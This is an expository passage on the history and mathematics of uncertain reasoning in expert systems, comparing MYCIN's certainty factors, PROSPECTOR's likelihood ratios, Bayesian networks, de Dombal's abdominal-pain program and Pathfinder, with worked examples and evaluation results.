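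Heckerman's remedy for the elicitation problem was to ask the expert to imagine that the hypothesis starts at 50% and say how probable it is after the finding. The prior odds are then 1, so the odds after the finding equal the likelihood ratio. An answer of 80% gives a likelihood ratio of 4, which is a certainty factor of 0.75 on MYCIN's scale.

### What the rules had to satisfy

Heckerman proved that certainty factors can be modular, meaning that a finding keeps the same factor whatever else is known, only if the findings are conditionally independent both when the hypothesis is true and when it is false. The second condition is harder to meet because "false" usually covers several different alternatives, a problem that PROSPECTOR's designers also met.

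Heckerman also required the network of rules to be a tree, with a single path from each finding to each conclusion. MYCIN's network was not a tree, and its developers added special procedures for findings connected to a conclusion by more than one path. He wrote that real applications rarely meet either condition.

When the first conclusion in a chain of rules was probably false, MYCIN ignored the next rule. But if a fact counts in favour of a hypothesis, its absence must count against that hypothesis, so each rule needs a second number for that case. Suppose being an extrovert supports doing social work with a certainty factor of 0.4, and not being one counts against it with −0.4. If someone likes solo backpacking, and so is probably not an extrovert, MYCIN's method leaves the belief about social work unchanged, while Heckerman's version lowers it by 0.2.

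### Rules that share a cause

Heckerman and Horvitz (1988) argued in *The Myth of Modularity in Rule-Based Systems* that better numbers would not have fixed the rules. All rules are modular in the sense that a programmer can add or delete one without editing the others. Rules are modular in a second sense only if the others also remain true after the change. The rule that parallel lines do not intersect holds however one learned that the lines are parallel and whatever else one knows, but whether an uncertain rule holds can depend on both.

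Their main example is a story by Jin Kim and Judea Pearl about a Mr Holmes. In the version that Heckerman later used, two neighbours telephone to say that Holmes's burglar alarm is sounding. One is a practical joker, so his call supports "the alarm sounded" with a certainty factor of only 0.5. The other is more reliable, and her call gets 0.9. Under a third rule, the alarm supports burglary with 0.99. Together the two calls give the alarm 0.95, and applying the third rule then gives burglary 0.94. Holmes then remembers that earthquakes can set off the alarm, and he hears a radio report of one.

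The earthquake report makes it more likely that the alarm sounded. A program with the rule "if earthquake then alarm" raises its belief in the alarm, and therefore its belief in a burglary. Holmes instead concludes that a burglary is less likely, because the earthquake explains the alarm. Adding a rule that an earthquake counts against burglary does not help, because the rule would also apply when nobody had telephoned, and in that case an earthquake is not evidence about burglary.

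A rule base can get the answer right if it has a separate rule for each combination of call and earthquake announcement. Heckerman and Horvitz write out these rules in *On the Expressiveness of Rule-based Systems for Reasoning with Uncertainty*. A call without an announcement supports burglary with a certainty factor of 0.8, a call with an announcement supports it with 0.1, and two more rules cover the cases without a call. Clancey proposed the same repair for his umbrella rules. It quickly becomes impractical, because if Holmes had to piece together a garbled broadcast from many small clues, the number of rules would grow exponentially with the number of clues.

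### Bayesian networks

Heckerman and Horvitz proposed the belief network as a remedy. It is now usually called a Bayesian network, a name Charniak (1991) preferred because it is neutral about whether the networks represent beliefs or causes. Several researchers had invented versions of the idea independently, and Pearl's 1988 book became the standard account.

A Bayesian network consists of a graph and a set of probability tables. The graph has a node for each uncertain variable and arrows between nodes, usually from cause to effect. A missing arrow represents an assumption of conditional independence. In Holmes's network, arrows run from burglary and earthquake to the alarm, from the alarm to each telephone call, and from the earthquake to the newscast. No arrow runs from burglary to the calls, because a burglary affects them only through the alarm. Each node has a table that gives its probabilities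 for every combination of values of the nodes that point to it. The alarm's table has rows for burglary alone, earthquake alone, both and neither. Multiplying the matching entries from all the tables gives the probability of any complete set of values for the variables, and summing over the unknowns gives the probability of a burglary.

Heckerman's tables for the story give a burglary a prior of 0.01%. The results of the two methods, worked out from his numbers, are:

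| Evidence | Factor for burglary from the rules | The factor as a likelihood ratio | Likelihood ratio in the network | Probability of burglary in the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two calls | 0.94 | 17 | 16 | 0.16% |
| Two calls and the newscast | 0.99 | 80 | 6 | 0.06% |

With only the calls as evidence, the rules are almost exactly right, even though both calls come from one alarm. This is because the rule base combines the calls into the intermediate conclusion "the alarm sounded" and then applies the link to burglary once. After the newscast, the network's probability that the alarm sounded rises from 17% to 73%, while its probability of burglary falls by more than half. The rules instead raise belief in burglary.

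### A node for the shared source

The news reports about Chernobyl have the same structure as the telephone calls. In the full example, from *Should we use Probability in Uncertain Inference Systems* (Henrion, 1986), all three reports rest on a single telephone interview. A rule that infers "thousands have died" directly from each report counts the interview three times. In a Bayesian network, the interview gets its own node, with an arrow into it from the number of deaths and an arrow out of it to each report.

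Some invented numbers show the effect. Suppose the prior probability of thousands of deaths is 20%. The person interviewed would say so with probability 80% if it were true and 20% if it were not, a likelihood ratio of 4. Each outlet reports thousands of deaths with probability 95% if the interview contained the claim, and 5% if it did not. One report then has a likelihood ratio of about 3.3. For three reports, the network adds up two possibilities, that the claim was in the interview and that it was not:

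- if thousands died: 0.8 × 0.95³ + 0.2 × 0.05³ = 0.686
- if they did not: 0.2 × 0.95³ + 0.8 × 0.05³ = 0.172

The three reports together have a likelihood ratio of 4.0, which gives a posterior of 50%. One report alone gives 46%, so the second and third add only 4 points. Multiplying the three reports' individual ratios of 3.3 would have given 90%. More reports can't raise the network's posterior above 50%, because they can only establish what was said in the interview, and that has a ratio of 4.

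The network avoids double counting only if its author knows about the interview. *Process, Structure, and Modularity in Reasoning with Uncertainty* (2013) describes a program that assumes reports are independent until it learns that they share a source, then withdraws the assumption and recalculates. A network can also include uncertainty about whether the reports share a source. If, before anyone reads them, the three reports are equally likely to come from one interview or from three separate ones, the invented numbers give 61%.

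An author who knew about the interview could also have protected a rule base by making "the interview contained the claim" an intermediate conclusion. Schocken suspected that experienced builders did this routinely. He noted that they often felt a system became more valid as they divided its knowledge more finely, and he argued that the extra intermediate steps made the remaining evidence closer to conditionally independent. This may partly explain why programs with such a narrow theoretical basis worked. The earthquake problem is harder to fix.

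Shortliffe came to accept much of this criticism of his own invention. In *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks* (1992), Heckerman and Shortliffe concluded that belief networks overcome many of the limitations of certainty factors and are a promising way to build practical expert systems.

### The case for one number per rule

Certainty factors took less work to specify than a network. The rules for Holmes's story need five numbers, and the network needs twelve. A node with ten yes-or-no causes needs a table with 1,024 rows unless its author makes a simplifying assumption. Horvitz and Heckerman acknowledged that modular rules are easier to obtain from experts, explain to users and maintain, and that this made it tempting to assume modularity even where it was wrong. Networks are also easy to maintain in some ways. If Holmes remembers that it is April Fools' Day, he adds one node with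 an arrow to the joker's call and revises only that call's table.

The exact values of the certainty factors also often had little effect on the results. Heavy rounding of MYCIN's factors had barely changed its drug recommendations, and Doyle's *Methodological Simplicity in Expert System Construction* (1983) described this insensitivity as an experimental finding about such systems generally. Heckerman thought it might explain why MYCIN succeeded despite the flaws he had found. Adams, like MYCIN's developers, attributed its success to short chains of reasoning, but he expected the method to fail in many other fields.

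In *Experimentally Comparing Uncertain Inference Systems to Probability*, Wise (1986) compared MYCIN's method and two others with probability theory and found all three usually accurate. But in some situations MYCIN's method did worse than random guessing or reversed the meaning of the evidence.

The hardest test came from internal medicine, where a patient may have several of hundreds of diseases at once. *Diagnosis of Multiple Faults* (Heckerman and Shwe, 1993) compared three models on 20 difficult published cases in which pathologists had established the diagnosis. All three used the same knowledge base of 600 diseases and 4,000 findings and the same probabilities, so any difference came from their assumptions about dependence. One model, mathematically equivalent to MYCIN's combining function, considered each disease separately and multiplied the likelihood ratios of all the findings.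 Another was a Bayesian network with a "noisy OR", which assumes that each disease present has its own independent chance of causing a finding. This simplification means the probability table for a finding needs only one number per disease, plus one for unlisted causes.

In the first case, the patient had 51 positive findings and four disorders. The network gave five diseases a probability above 50%. The model equivalent to certainty factors gave a probability above 50% to 43 of the 50 diseases the network ranked most likely. It made the same mistake as the rules did with Holmes's earthquake, counting a finding in full towards every disease that could cause it, even when another disease already explained it. This model took less than a second per case, whereas the network needed up to three hours on a desktop computer of the time. The network agreed best with the pathologists overall, but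 in three of the 20 cases it ranked the true diagnosis 74th, 116th and 212th.

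## PROSPECTOR and its likelihood ratios

SRI International, a research institute in California, built the program PROSPECTOR in the 1970s to advise geologists on where to look for ore. Its designers used Bayes' rule openly, whereas MYCIN's developers had tried to do without it. *PROSPECTOR* (Hart, Duda and Einaudi, 1978) describes how the program represented each type of ore deposit as a network of inference rules leading from field observations, through intermediate conclusions, to the deposit. This made the independence assumption explicit, though the assumption could still be false. It also showed that the probabilities experts gave contradicted one another, a problem that MYCIN's single number per rule had hidden.

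### Two ratios for each rule

A PROSPECTOR rule has the form "if E, then H", where E is a piece of evidence and H a hypothesis. It carries two likelihood ratios, one for when E is present and one for when E is absent:

LS = P(E | H) / P(E | not H)

LN = P(not E | H) / P(not E | not H)

LS stands for logical sufficiency and LN for logical necessity. A large LS means that finding E strongly supports H, and an LN close to 0 means that H is very unlikely without E.

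Suppose a certain altered rock occurs at 80% of sites with a deposit and 20% of sites without one. Then LS is 0.8/0.2 = 4 and LN is 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. With a prior of 20%, finding the rock raises the probability of a deposit to 50%, as a positive test with the same figures did for the patient. If the rock is known to be absent, a MYCIN rule would have no effect, but PROSPECTOR multiplies the prior odds of 0.25 by LN, which gives odds of 0.0625, or a probability of 5.9%.

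When several rules supported one hypothesis, the program multiplied the prior odds by one ratio from each rule. If the geologist finds both the rock and a second sign with a ratio of 3, the odds are 0.25 × 4 × 3 = 3, or 75%. This is right only if the signs are conditionally independent, both at sites with a deposit and at sites without one. Within a single rule, PROSPECTOR took the lowest probability among conditions joined by AND and the highest among those joined by OR, much as MYCIN did with its factors.

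### When an expert's numbers disagree

An expert cannot choose LS and LN independently. If finding a sign favours the hypothesis, not finding it must count against the hypothesis, so an LS above 1 requires an LN below 1. But a geologist may sincerely say that finding the rock is encouraging and that not finding it means nothing. That amounts to ratios such as an LS of 4 and an LN of 1, which no set of probabilities can produce.

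A less obvious conflict involves the prior probability of the evidence, E. In a network, E is often the conclusion of other rules, so it needs its own prior. In the example, 20% of sites have a deposit and 80% do not, so the numbers already imply a prior of 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32. If the expert separately puts the prior probability of finding the rock at 50%, the program has two values for the same probability.

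The conflict has no effect when the user is certain whether the rock is present. When the user is unsure, perhaps because the samples are weathered, the natural calculation is to average the two posteriors, weighted by the user's probability for the rock. A user who says 50% gets 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 5.9% = 28%. But 50% is the expert's own prior for the rock, so this user has learned nothing, and the probability of a deposit should have stayed at 20%. A user who says 40% has slight evidence against the rock, which is a favourable sign, but the probability of a deposit still rises, to 24%. The next rule in the network takes that figure as its input.

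Duda and colleagues regarded such inconsistencies as usual in collections of subjective statements, and they modified the updating method to cope with them. PROSPECTOR fixed three points: the posterior when the evidence is false, the prior of the hypothesis when the evidence stands at its own prior, and the posterior when the evidence is true. It then drew straight lines between them. For the example, the two methods compare as follows:

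| User's probability that the rock is present | Weighted average | PROSPECTOR's interpolation |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.9% | 5.9% |
| 40% | 24% | 17% |
| 50% (the expert's prior) | 28% | 20% |
| 80% | 41% | 38% |
| 100% | 50% | 50% |

To combine this rule with others, the program converted the interpolated probability back to a ratio. A probability of 38% is odds of 0.61, which is 2.45 times the prior odds, so the rule contributes a ratio of 2.45 instead of 4 when the user is 80% sure of the rock.

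Interpolation keeps the program at its priors until a user supplies some information, and it ensures that evidence moves a hypothesis in the right direction. If the expert's numbers are consistent, the three points already lie on one line and interpolation changes nothing. Otherwise, it hides the inconsistency without showing whether the expert was wrong about the 4, the 0.25, the 20% or the 50%, and the answers between the fixed points depend on which of these was wrong.

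### More than two hypotheses

A geologist often wants to know which of several types of deposit a site contains. Suppose exactly one of three types is present and each has a prior probability of one third. Two findings each occur with probability 80% under the first type, 40% under the second and 10% under the third, and the findings are independent given the type. Multiplying the two probabilities for each type gives 0.64, 0.16 and 0.01, and dividing by their sum gives posterior probabilities of 79%, 20% and 1%.

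PROSPECTOR's formula instead compares each type with "not this type". For the first type, the likelihood ratio is 0.8 divided by 0.25 (the average for the other two types), which is 3.2. Multiplying the prior odds of 0.5 by this ratio once for each of the two findings gives odds of 5.12, or a probability of 84%. The same calculation gives the second type 28% and the third 1%, so the three probabilities add up to 113%. The formula fails because the findings are dependent among sites that lack the first type. Both findings are more common under the second type than under the third, so seeing one makes the other more likely.

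Pednault, Zucker and Muresan argued in 1981 that if a designer makes both independence assumptions for every hypothesis in a set of three or more that are mutually exclusive and exhaustive, no evidence can change any probability. If so, the Bayesian part of a program like PROSPECTOR would be useless for such sets when applied strictly.

Their claim was false as stated. Glymour (1985), in *Independence Assumptions and Bayesian Updating*, gave a counterexample with three equally likely hypotheses. One finding is a coin toss unrelated to them, and the other occurs exactly when the first hypothesis is true. Both assumptions hold, yet the second finding proves the first hypothesis and rules out the others. Glymour traced the mistake to a 1972 theorem by Hussain whose derivation contains an algebraic error. He left open whether the claim would hold if evidence could never rule a hypothesis out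 completely.

Johnson (1985), in *Independence and Bayesian Updating Methods*, showed that it would not, and then proved a weaker result. With three or more hypotheses, the two assumptions together imply that, for each hypothesis, at most one finding can change its probability. One of his examples has four equally likely hypotheses and two findings. The first finding lowers the first hypothesis from 25% to 17%, raises the second to 33%, and leaves the other two unchanged. The second finding affects only the third and fourth.

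The proof is short. For each hypothesis H, the two assumptions give an equation that links the probabilities of the two findings, separately and together. Adding these equations over all n hypotheses gives

(n − 2) × P(E₁) × P(E₂) = (n − 2) × P(E₁ and E₂)

With two hypotheses both sides are zero, so there is no restriction. With three or more, the findings must be independent in the whole population. Putting that back into the equation for a single hypothesis gives

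[P(E₁) − P(E₁ | H)] × [P(E₂) − P(E₂ | H)] = 0

At least one of the brackets must be zero, which means that at least one finding is irrelevant to H.

A program that combines many clues about one hypothesis therefore cannot satisfy both assumptions when there are several alternatives. Johnson pointed out that Duda, Hart and Nilsson had made the assumptions for a single hypothesis and its negation, where they are consistent, and that the mistake was applying both to larger sets. The remedy was to keep independence given each hypothesis and drop independence given its negation. For instance, two instruments with separate errors give independent readings once the true value is known. If we know only that the value is not 10, the readings still depend on each other, because both follow the true value. Judea Pearl and Jin Kim had already argued for keeping only the first assumption, as the calculation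 that gave 79%, 20% and 1% does. The problem also mattered outside geology, since *Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors* notes that MYCIN contained sets of more than two exclusive hypotheses.

### Measuring the error

The theorem shows that the assumptions cannot all be true, but a formula with false assumptions may still give nearly correct answers. Ben Wise and a group at the aerospace company McDonnell Douglas measured PROSPECTOR's error in papers for the Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence meetings of 1986 to 1989. They generated small problems whose true probabilities they knew, calculated PROSPECTOR's numbers from those probabilities, and compared its answers with the correct ones. Calculating the numbers removed human error in estimating them.

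*Evaluation of Uncertain Inference Models I* (Yadrick, Perrin and colleagues, 2013) started with 800 randomly generated networks, each with two pieces of evidence and one conclusion. The two pieces were independent in half of the networks and associated in the other half. The group kept only 139 networks. In many of the discarded ones the evidence interacted, for example when one finding supported the conclusion but both together counted against it, and PROSPECTOR's error often exceeded 0.5. Clancey's umbrella rules would have been among the discarded cases.

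The group tested each remaining network with 25 combinations of user answers, for a total of 3,475 cases. The mean error was 0.014 with independent evidence and 0.022 with associated evidence. The largest error in each network averaged 0.055 and 0.083, respectively. Dependence raised the error by about half, but the error was small to begin with.

These figures understate the method's error, partly because of the discarded networks and partly because random tables rarely contain two findings that are nearly copies of each other, which is where double counting does most harm. From a prior of 50%, two identical findings with a likelihood ratio of 4 would produce an error of 0.14. The "independent" networks also violated PROSPECTOR's assumption that findings are independent given the conclusion, because their findings were independent only in the whole population. In one of them, the conclusion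 had a probability of 10% with neither finding, 50% with either alone, and 90% with both, where PROSPECTOR's formula gives 84%.

Yadrick and colleagues also found that the program's error grew with the strength of the evidence. In a case modelled on parts of real mineral-exploration networks, where findings were rare but strongly indicative, its answers were very inaccurate over a wide range of user responses.

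Wise had tested larger structures, using 36 rule sets of up to twelve rules, some with shared conditions or correlated inputs. He scored each method so that 1 was perfect and 0 was no better than random guessing. PROSPECTOR's method, like some others, scored 0 or below on at least one rule set. A simpler probability formula that also assumed conditional independence never scored below 0.64, so that assumption alone cannot explain PROSPECTOR's worst results.

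Builders of expert systems responded to such results by saying that in practice they would tune the numbers until the output looked right. Wise, Perrin and colleagues (2013), in *The Role of Tuning Uncertain Inference Systems*, therefore had a computer find the best possible numbers for each method on each of 109 random networks. They compared MYCIN and PROSPECTOR with two simple methods. One was a linear equation that adds a fixed amount for each finding. The other, the independence model, stores the probability of the conclusion for every combination of findings. When the user is unsure of the findings, it averages these probabilities, treating the findings as independent.

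| Method | Numbers needed per network | Average error after tuning | Error on the worst network |
|---|---|---|---|
| PROSPECTOR | 7 | 0.047 | 0.148 |
| MYCIN | 5 | 0.048 | 0.156 |
| Linear equation | 3 | 0.048 | 0.152 |
| Independence model | 4 | 0.006 | 0.036 |

PROSPECTOR uses seven numbers but was no more accurate than an equation with three. The two went wrong on the same networks, and their errors had a correlation of 0.99. Both were accurate only when the effects of the findings were additive. When the probability with both findings present differed from the value given by adding their separate effects, the error rose in proportion to the difference, and no tuning removed it.

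The independence model did best because it contains a number for both findings together. With only two findings, that number completes the table, so the model must be right whenever the user is certain. This is the same repair as Clancey's, and it too soon becomes impractical as findings are added. The model's success is therefore poor evidence that assuming independence is harmless.

PROSPECTOR seems to perform worse than the independence model even when its own assumptions hold. In *Satisfaction of Assumptions is a Weak Predictor of Performance*, Wise (2013) generated networks that met PROSPECTOR's conditional independence assumptions exactly. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 matches the linear equation's performance, PROSPECTOR scored 0.52 and the independence model scored 0.90. Since the assumptions held, Wise attributed PROSPECTOR's lower score to its approximate treatment of uncertain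 evidence.

That verdict depends on what a user's answer means. Suppose a hypothesis starts at 50%, two findings each have an LS of 4 and an LN of 0.25, and the user is 80% sure of each finding. PROSPECTOR gives 82%, while the standard that Wise used gives 76%. If each 80% reflects only what the user saw of that finding, 82% is correct. If each 80% is the user's final belief, it already includes support from the other finding through the hypothesis, and multiplying counts that support again. A program that asks users how sure they are therefore has to specify which of the two they should report.

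### Numbers from people

The tests above all gave the formulas accurate numbers. In *Comparing Expert Systems Built Using Different Uncertain Inference Systems*, Vaughan, Perrin and colleagues (2013) had people supply the numbers instead. Sixty McDonnell Douglas volunteers learned to judge from temperature and pressure readings whether a fictitious machine was faulty, and practised until they were right about 85% of the time. The machine was faulty in 90% of cases when both readings were high, 20% when only one was high, and 10% when neither was. Each volunteer then built a small expert system using one of six methods, with ten people per method, and adjusted it until they were satisfied.

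| Method | Correct when the readings agreed | Correct when only one was high |
|---|---|---|
| PROSPECTOR | 85% | 26% |
| EMYCIN (MYCIN's method as a general tool) | 90% | 31% |
| Linear equation | 85% | 53% |
| Independence model | 87% | 74% |

When only one reading was high, always answering "working" would have been right about 80% of the time. The PROSPECTOR systems mostly answered "faulty" in these cases, although their builders had been no more likely than anyone else to give that answer during training.

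The error came from the volunteers' estimates, not from PROSPECTOR's formula. With likelihood ratios calculated from the true frequencies, about 3.2 for a high reading and 0.22 for a normal one, the formula gives a 32% chance of a fault when one reading is high and the other is normal. That is too high, but still correctly below 50%. Vaughan and colleagues found that the volunteers' estimates were inflated. On a scale from 0 to 1, the PROSPECTOR group's estimates for a single high reading averaged 0.80 and 0.71, against 0.43 and 0.40 in the independence group.

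The volunteers may have correctly answered a different question, namely how often the machine was faulty when the temperature was high, whatever the pressure. It was faulty in 69% of those cases, because the pressure was usually high too. Someone asked to weigh a high temperature by itself can easily recall those cases and give a weight that already includes much of the effect of the pressure. The program then needs a strong contrary weight from a normal pressure reading to cancel that effect. The questions for the independence model specified that one reading was high and the other normal, which leaves less room for this mistake.

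### The molybdenum prediction

PROSPECTOR is best known for a prediction about Mount Tolman in Washington State, which Campbell, Hollister, Duda and Hart reported in *Science* in 1982. Geologists had partly explored the site for molybdenum, and the program used the field data to identify a promising unexplored area. Drilling later found molybdenum there.

The prediction was a real test, because nobody knew the answer when the program gave it. Its success shows that the rules contained useful geological knowledge and that the calculation did not spoil it. It reveals much less about the accuracy of the probabilities, since a company would drill at a site rated 67% and also at one that double counting had inflated to 94%. One success even slightly favours the inflated figure, because success is 1.4 times as likely at 94% as at 67%. Finding out whether the program's probabilities were inflated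 would take drilling at many sites, including some that it rated poorly.

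## De Dombal's program and Pathfinder

A hospital can test a diagnosis program far more thoroughly than a mining company could test PROSPECTOR, because new patients arrive every day and surgery often reveals the correct diagnosis. In 1971 F. T. de Dombal, a surgeon at the University of Leeds, and his colleagues ran such a test on a program that diagnosed acute (sudden) abdominal pain, such as that of suspected appendicitis.

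The program's probabilities came from the records of earlier patients, not from experts. Bland explains in *The Bayesian approach to computer-aided diagnosis* that the prior probability of a disease is easy to estimate from a large set of records, as the proportion of past patients who had it. The probability of a patient's symptoms given a disease is harder to estimate, because no hospital has enough records to cover every combination of symptoms. De Dombal's team therefore assumed that symptoms were conditionally independent given the disease and multiplied one probability per symptom. *Bayesian diagnostic probabilities without assuming independence of symptoms*, by Gammerman and Thatcher, reports that most diagnosis programs made the same assumption, and analyses records of abdominal pain without it.

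### The Leeds trial and its successor

The program chose among six diseases, such as appendicitis, gallbladder inflammation and a perforated ulcer, and a seventh category, "non-specific abdominal pain", for pain with no apparent cause. Over eleven months the researchers studied 304 emergency patients, almost half of whom turned out to belong in the seventh category. They entered what the registrar, a surgeon still in training, found at the first examination, and did not show the surgeons the program's answer. Then they compared the program's and the surgeons' diagnoses with the final ones.

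| Who made the diagnosis | Correct |
|---|---|
| Program | 91.8% |
| Most senior clinician to see the patient | 79.6% |
| Registrars | 77.0% |
| House surgeons (the most junior doctors) | 72.2% |

The comparison put the program at a disadvantage. It counted ten patients as errors because their condition was not on the program's list or because the doctors could not agree on the findings. Senior clinicians also often saw the patient hours later, when the signs had become clearer. Yet they diagnosed appendicitis in 27 patients with non-specific pain, against the program's six, and missed ten of the 85 real cases of appendicitis, against the program's one. Caution could explain the extra diagnoses, since missing appendicitis is dangerous, but it doesn't explain the missed cases.

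The trial also gives some evidence about whether the program was overconfident. On average, it gave a probability of 84.7% to the disease that turned out to be correct. In the 279 cases it got right, that disease was its first choice. In the 25 cases it got wrong, the probabilities of its first choice and the correct disease added up to at most 100%. Across all 304 cases, the probability of its first choice therefore averaged at most 93%, close to its accuracy of 92%. So the program was not badly overconfident overall, although it may have been much too sure for some patients and not sure enough for others.

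The program did less well elsewhere. *Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain* (Adams, Chan and colleagues, 1986) reported a trial with 16,737 patients in eight centres. After a baseline period, the hospitals gave doctors a structured form for recording the signs and a small computer that ran the program, which used records of 6,000 earlier patients from 13 countries. The first doctor to see the patient made the right diagnosis in 45.6% of cases before the change and 65.3% after it. Among patients with appendicitis, the share whose appendix had burst before surgery fell from 23.7% to 11.5%. Deaths fell from 1.20% to 0.92% of patients, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

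Much of the improvement did not need Bayes' rule. In four of the centres, the researchers gave different groups of doctors different tools. Accuracy rose from 45.7% to 56.7% with the form alone, and to 64.8% when doctors also had the computer. The form may have helped by making inexperienced doctors look for every sign. The program by itself was right in 68.2% of the 5,739 cases it analysed, far below its 91.8% in Leeds. Adams and colleagues found their lower results understandable, because the Leeds study had used registrars and theirs used more junior doctors. The formula had not changed, so the fall probably came from the findings entered, the records behind the probabilities, or a different mix of patients.

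### Why the right diagnosis can survive a wrong assumption

Symptoms of abdominal disease are plainly not independent. Pain low on the right side and tenderness in the same place tend to occur together whatever the cause. To see what this does to a ranking, suppose that 30% of patients have appendicitis, 60% have non-specific pain and 10% have gallbladder inflammation. Pain low on the right occurs in 80%, 20% and 10% of them, respectively. Suppose also that two further signs always accompany this pain, so that they add no information. These numbers are invented, but the pattern is general:

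| Disease | Prior | Sign counted once (correct) | Counted twice | Counted three times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appendicitis | 30% | 65% | 88% | 97% |
| Non-specific pain | 60% | 32% | 11% | 3% |
| Gallbladder inflammation | 10% | 3% | 0.5% | 0.1% |

The program ranks the diseases in the same order whether it counts the sign once or three times. Counting a sign again only widens the lead of the disease it favours, so the first choice does not change if that disease is already ahead. A surgeon who operates on the most probable disease would treat this patient correctly, but one who requires a probability above 80% would operate by mistake, because the true probability is 65%.

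Overcounting a sign can change the first choice when the sign favours a disease that should have stayed second. This happened with the patient whose file listed one positive result three times and two negative results once each. The risk is greatest when the leading diseases have similar probabilities. In clear cases, wrongly treating findings as independent mainly distorts the probabilities.

Domingos and Pazzani showed that the simple classifier gives correct probabilities in only a vanishingly small part of the conditions under which it picks the correct class. Their tests also suggest that the amount of dependence between attributes is a poor guide to where the classifier will fail. It came first among four learning programs on a data set about labour negotiations, where the average dependence between pairs of attributes was 0.47 on their scale. On chess endgames the average was only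 0.015, yet the classifier came last, with 88.0% accuracy against 99.2% for the best program. The scale measures dependence only between pairs, and the outcome of an endgame may depend on how several features of the position combine.

Modelling the dependence does not always help either. Domingos and Pazzani describe work by Friedman, Geiger and Goldszmidt in which Bayesian networks learned from data usually did no better than the simple classifier and were sometimes much less accurate. Networks in which each attribute could depend on at most one other did best. Each added dependence requires estimating more probabilities from the same records, and the extra estimation errors can reduce accuracy more than the false assumption of independence did. The simple classifier's success was already well known among statisticians when *Idiot's Bayes* (Hand and Yu, 2001) reviewed the evidence for it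 and the explanations others had offered.

When the numbers come from an expert instead of from records, the limits are the expert's time and how well they can answer the questions. The Pathfinder project measured both.

### Three formulas for the same expert

Pathfinder helped hospital pathologists identify lymph node diseases from tissue under a microscope. Researchers at Stanford and the University of Southern California began the project in 1983, and the pathologist Bharat Nathwani supplied the medical knowledge. Diagnosis was hard because the program had to distinguish more than 50 diseases using over 100 findings.

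The team first combined the evidence with a method inspired by Dempster–Shafer theory, which lets a piece of evidence give part of its weight to a hypothesis and leave the rest uncommitted. Weak support for a disease therefore does not count as support for its absence. Dempster's rule combines the weights from several pieces of evidence by multiplying them, assuming the pieces are independent.

While Nathwani was running cases, his colleagues replaced this method with Bayes' theorem without telling him. He asked, "What did you do to the program? This is fantastic!" David Heckerman, a member of the team, then set up a formal test, since some researchers were arguing that the choice of formula made little difference in large systems. Heckerman (2013), in *An Empirical Comparison of Three Inference Methods*, gave three formulas exactly the same probabilities from Nathwani:

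- **Simple Bayes** assumes that findings are independent given each disease, as the Leeds program did.
- **Odds-likelihood updating** also assumes independence given the absence of each disease. This is PROSPECTOR's method, whose probabilities for exclusive diseases don't add up to 100%, so Heckerman rescaled them.
- **"Naive Dempster–Shafer"** takes the probability of a disease given one finding as that finding's support for the disease, and leaves the rest uncommitted. For each further finding it removes the same kind of share of the remaining doubt, as MYCIN's function for favourable evidence does.

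The team had already merged the most obviously dependent findings. For instance, they combined the size and the distribution of dead tissue into a single finding with four values.

A trainee pathologist recorded the findings for 26 cases that other hospitals had referred to Nathwani. Heckerman dropped two cases because their findings were confusing and both probabilistic methods had given every disease a probability of zero. For the other 24, Nathwani rated each formula's list of probabilities from 0 to 10 without knowing which formula had produced it. He also gave his own probabilities and judged how bad each possible misdiagnosis would be for the patient. Heckerman used these to work out the best diagnosis for each case and how much worse for the patient any other would be, measured in micromorts (one-in-a-million chances of death).

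| Method | Mean rating | Best diagnosis chosen (of 24) | Average cost of errors (micromorts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Bayes | 8.52 | 17 | 831 |
| Odds-likelihood | 7.33 | 17 | 831 |
| Naive Dempster–Shafer | 0.03 | 12 | 10,587 |

The worst method's extra loss was about 10,000 micromorts, which is a 1% risk of death for each patient. Yet even a method whose probabilities Nathwani considered worthless chose the best diagnosis in half of the cases.

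Heckerman found two faults in it. The first is that it counted the prior again with every finding, because the probability of a disease given one finding already contains the prior. For example, if a disease has a prior of 10% and ten findings are unrelated to it, each finding leaves the probability at 10%, but the formula combines the ten into 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. The second fault, which Heckerman suspected was more serious, is that a finding that rules out a disease contributes zero support, which leaves the disease's score unchanged. Both faults come from this use of Dempster–Shafer theory, so the result does not show that the theory itself is flawed.

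Simple Bayes and odds-likelihood led to equally good diagnoses. Nathwani preferred the probabilities from simple Bayes, and although that preference had about a 7% chance of arising by luck, Heckerman could explain it. Suppose three diseases are equally probable and a kind of finding occurs in 80%, 60% and 20% of cases. As such findings accumulate, simple Bayes moves towards certainty in the first disease. The odds-likelihood method compares each disease with the average of the other two, which gives ratios of 2 for the first disease and 1.2 for the second. Both ratios are above 1, so the probabilities of both diseases approach 1, and rescaling them to sum to 1 leaves each disease with half.

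In five cases, however, Nathwani preferred the odds-likelihood probabilities. Some dependence among the findings seems to have remained in these cases, so simple Bayes counted the shared evidence more than once and gave overconfident probabilities. The odds-likelihood method overcounted too, but it also made a second false assumption that tended to flatten differences, which partly offset the overcounting.

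### The price of a network

Before modelling the remaining dependence, the team had to correct the probabilities. Heckerman (1991), in *Probabilistic Similarity Networks*, recalls that Nathwani had given a probability of 0 to many findings that were merely rare in a disease. When a program multiplies probabilities, a single 0 rules out the disease whatever the other evidence. These zeros caused errors in over 10% of the cases in an early evaluation, and Heckerman considered them a more serious problem than the neglect of dependence. Nathwani had also assigned the probabilities one disease at a time, and found that he much preferred to take one finding and compare it across all the diseases. He therefore assigned every probability again in that order. The result was Pathfinder III, which still assumed independence.

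For Pathfinder IV, Heckerman and Nathwani wanted a Bayesian network with arrows between dependent findings. Their first attempt to draw one for the whole subject failed. Heckerman then split the task into comparisons between pairs of similar diseases. Nathwani linked each disease to those a pathologist might confuse with it. For each linked pair, he drew a small network containing only the findings that help tell the two apart. A program merged the small networks into one.

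The full network needed 74,854 probabilities, 4.5 times as many as the version that assumed the findings were independent. Nathwani gave fewer than a fifth of them, because he first sorted the diseases into groups in which a finding was equally probable. For example, the probability of finding dead tissue depends on how aggressive a disease is, so he could use one set of probabilities for all diseases of similar aggressiveness.

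| | Pathfinder III (independent) | Pathfinder IV (network) |
|---|---|---|
| Diseases and findings | 60 and 112 | 63 and 108 |
| Hours spent on the network's structure | none | 35 |
| Probabilities the system needed | 16,620 | 74,854 |
| Probabilities the expert gave | 16,620 | 13,736 |
| Hours spent giving them | 35–40 | 39 |
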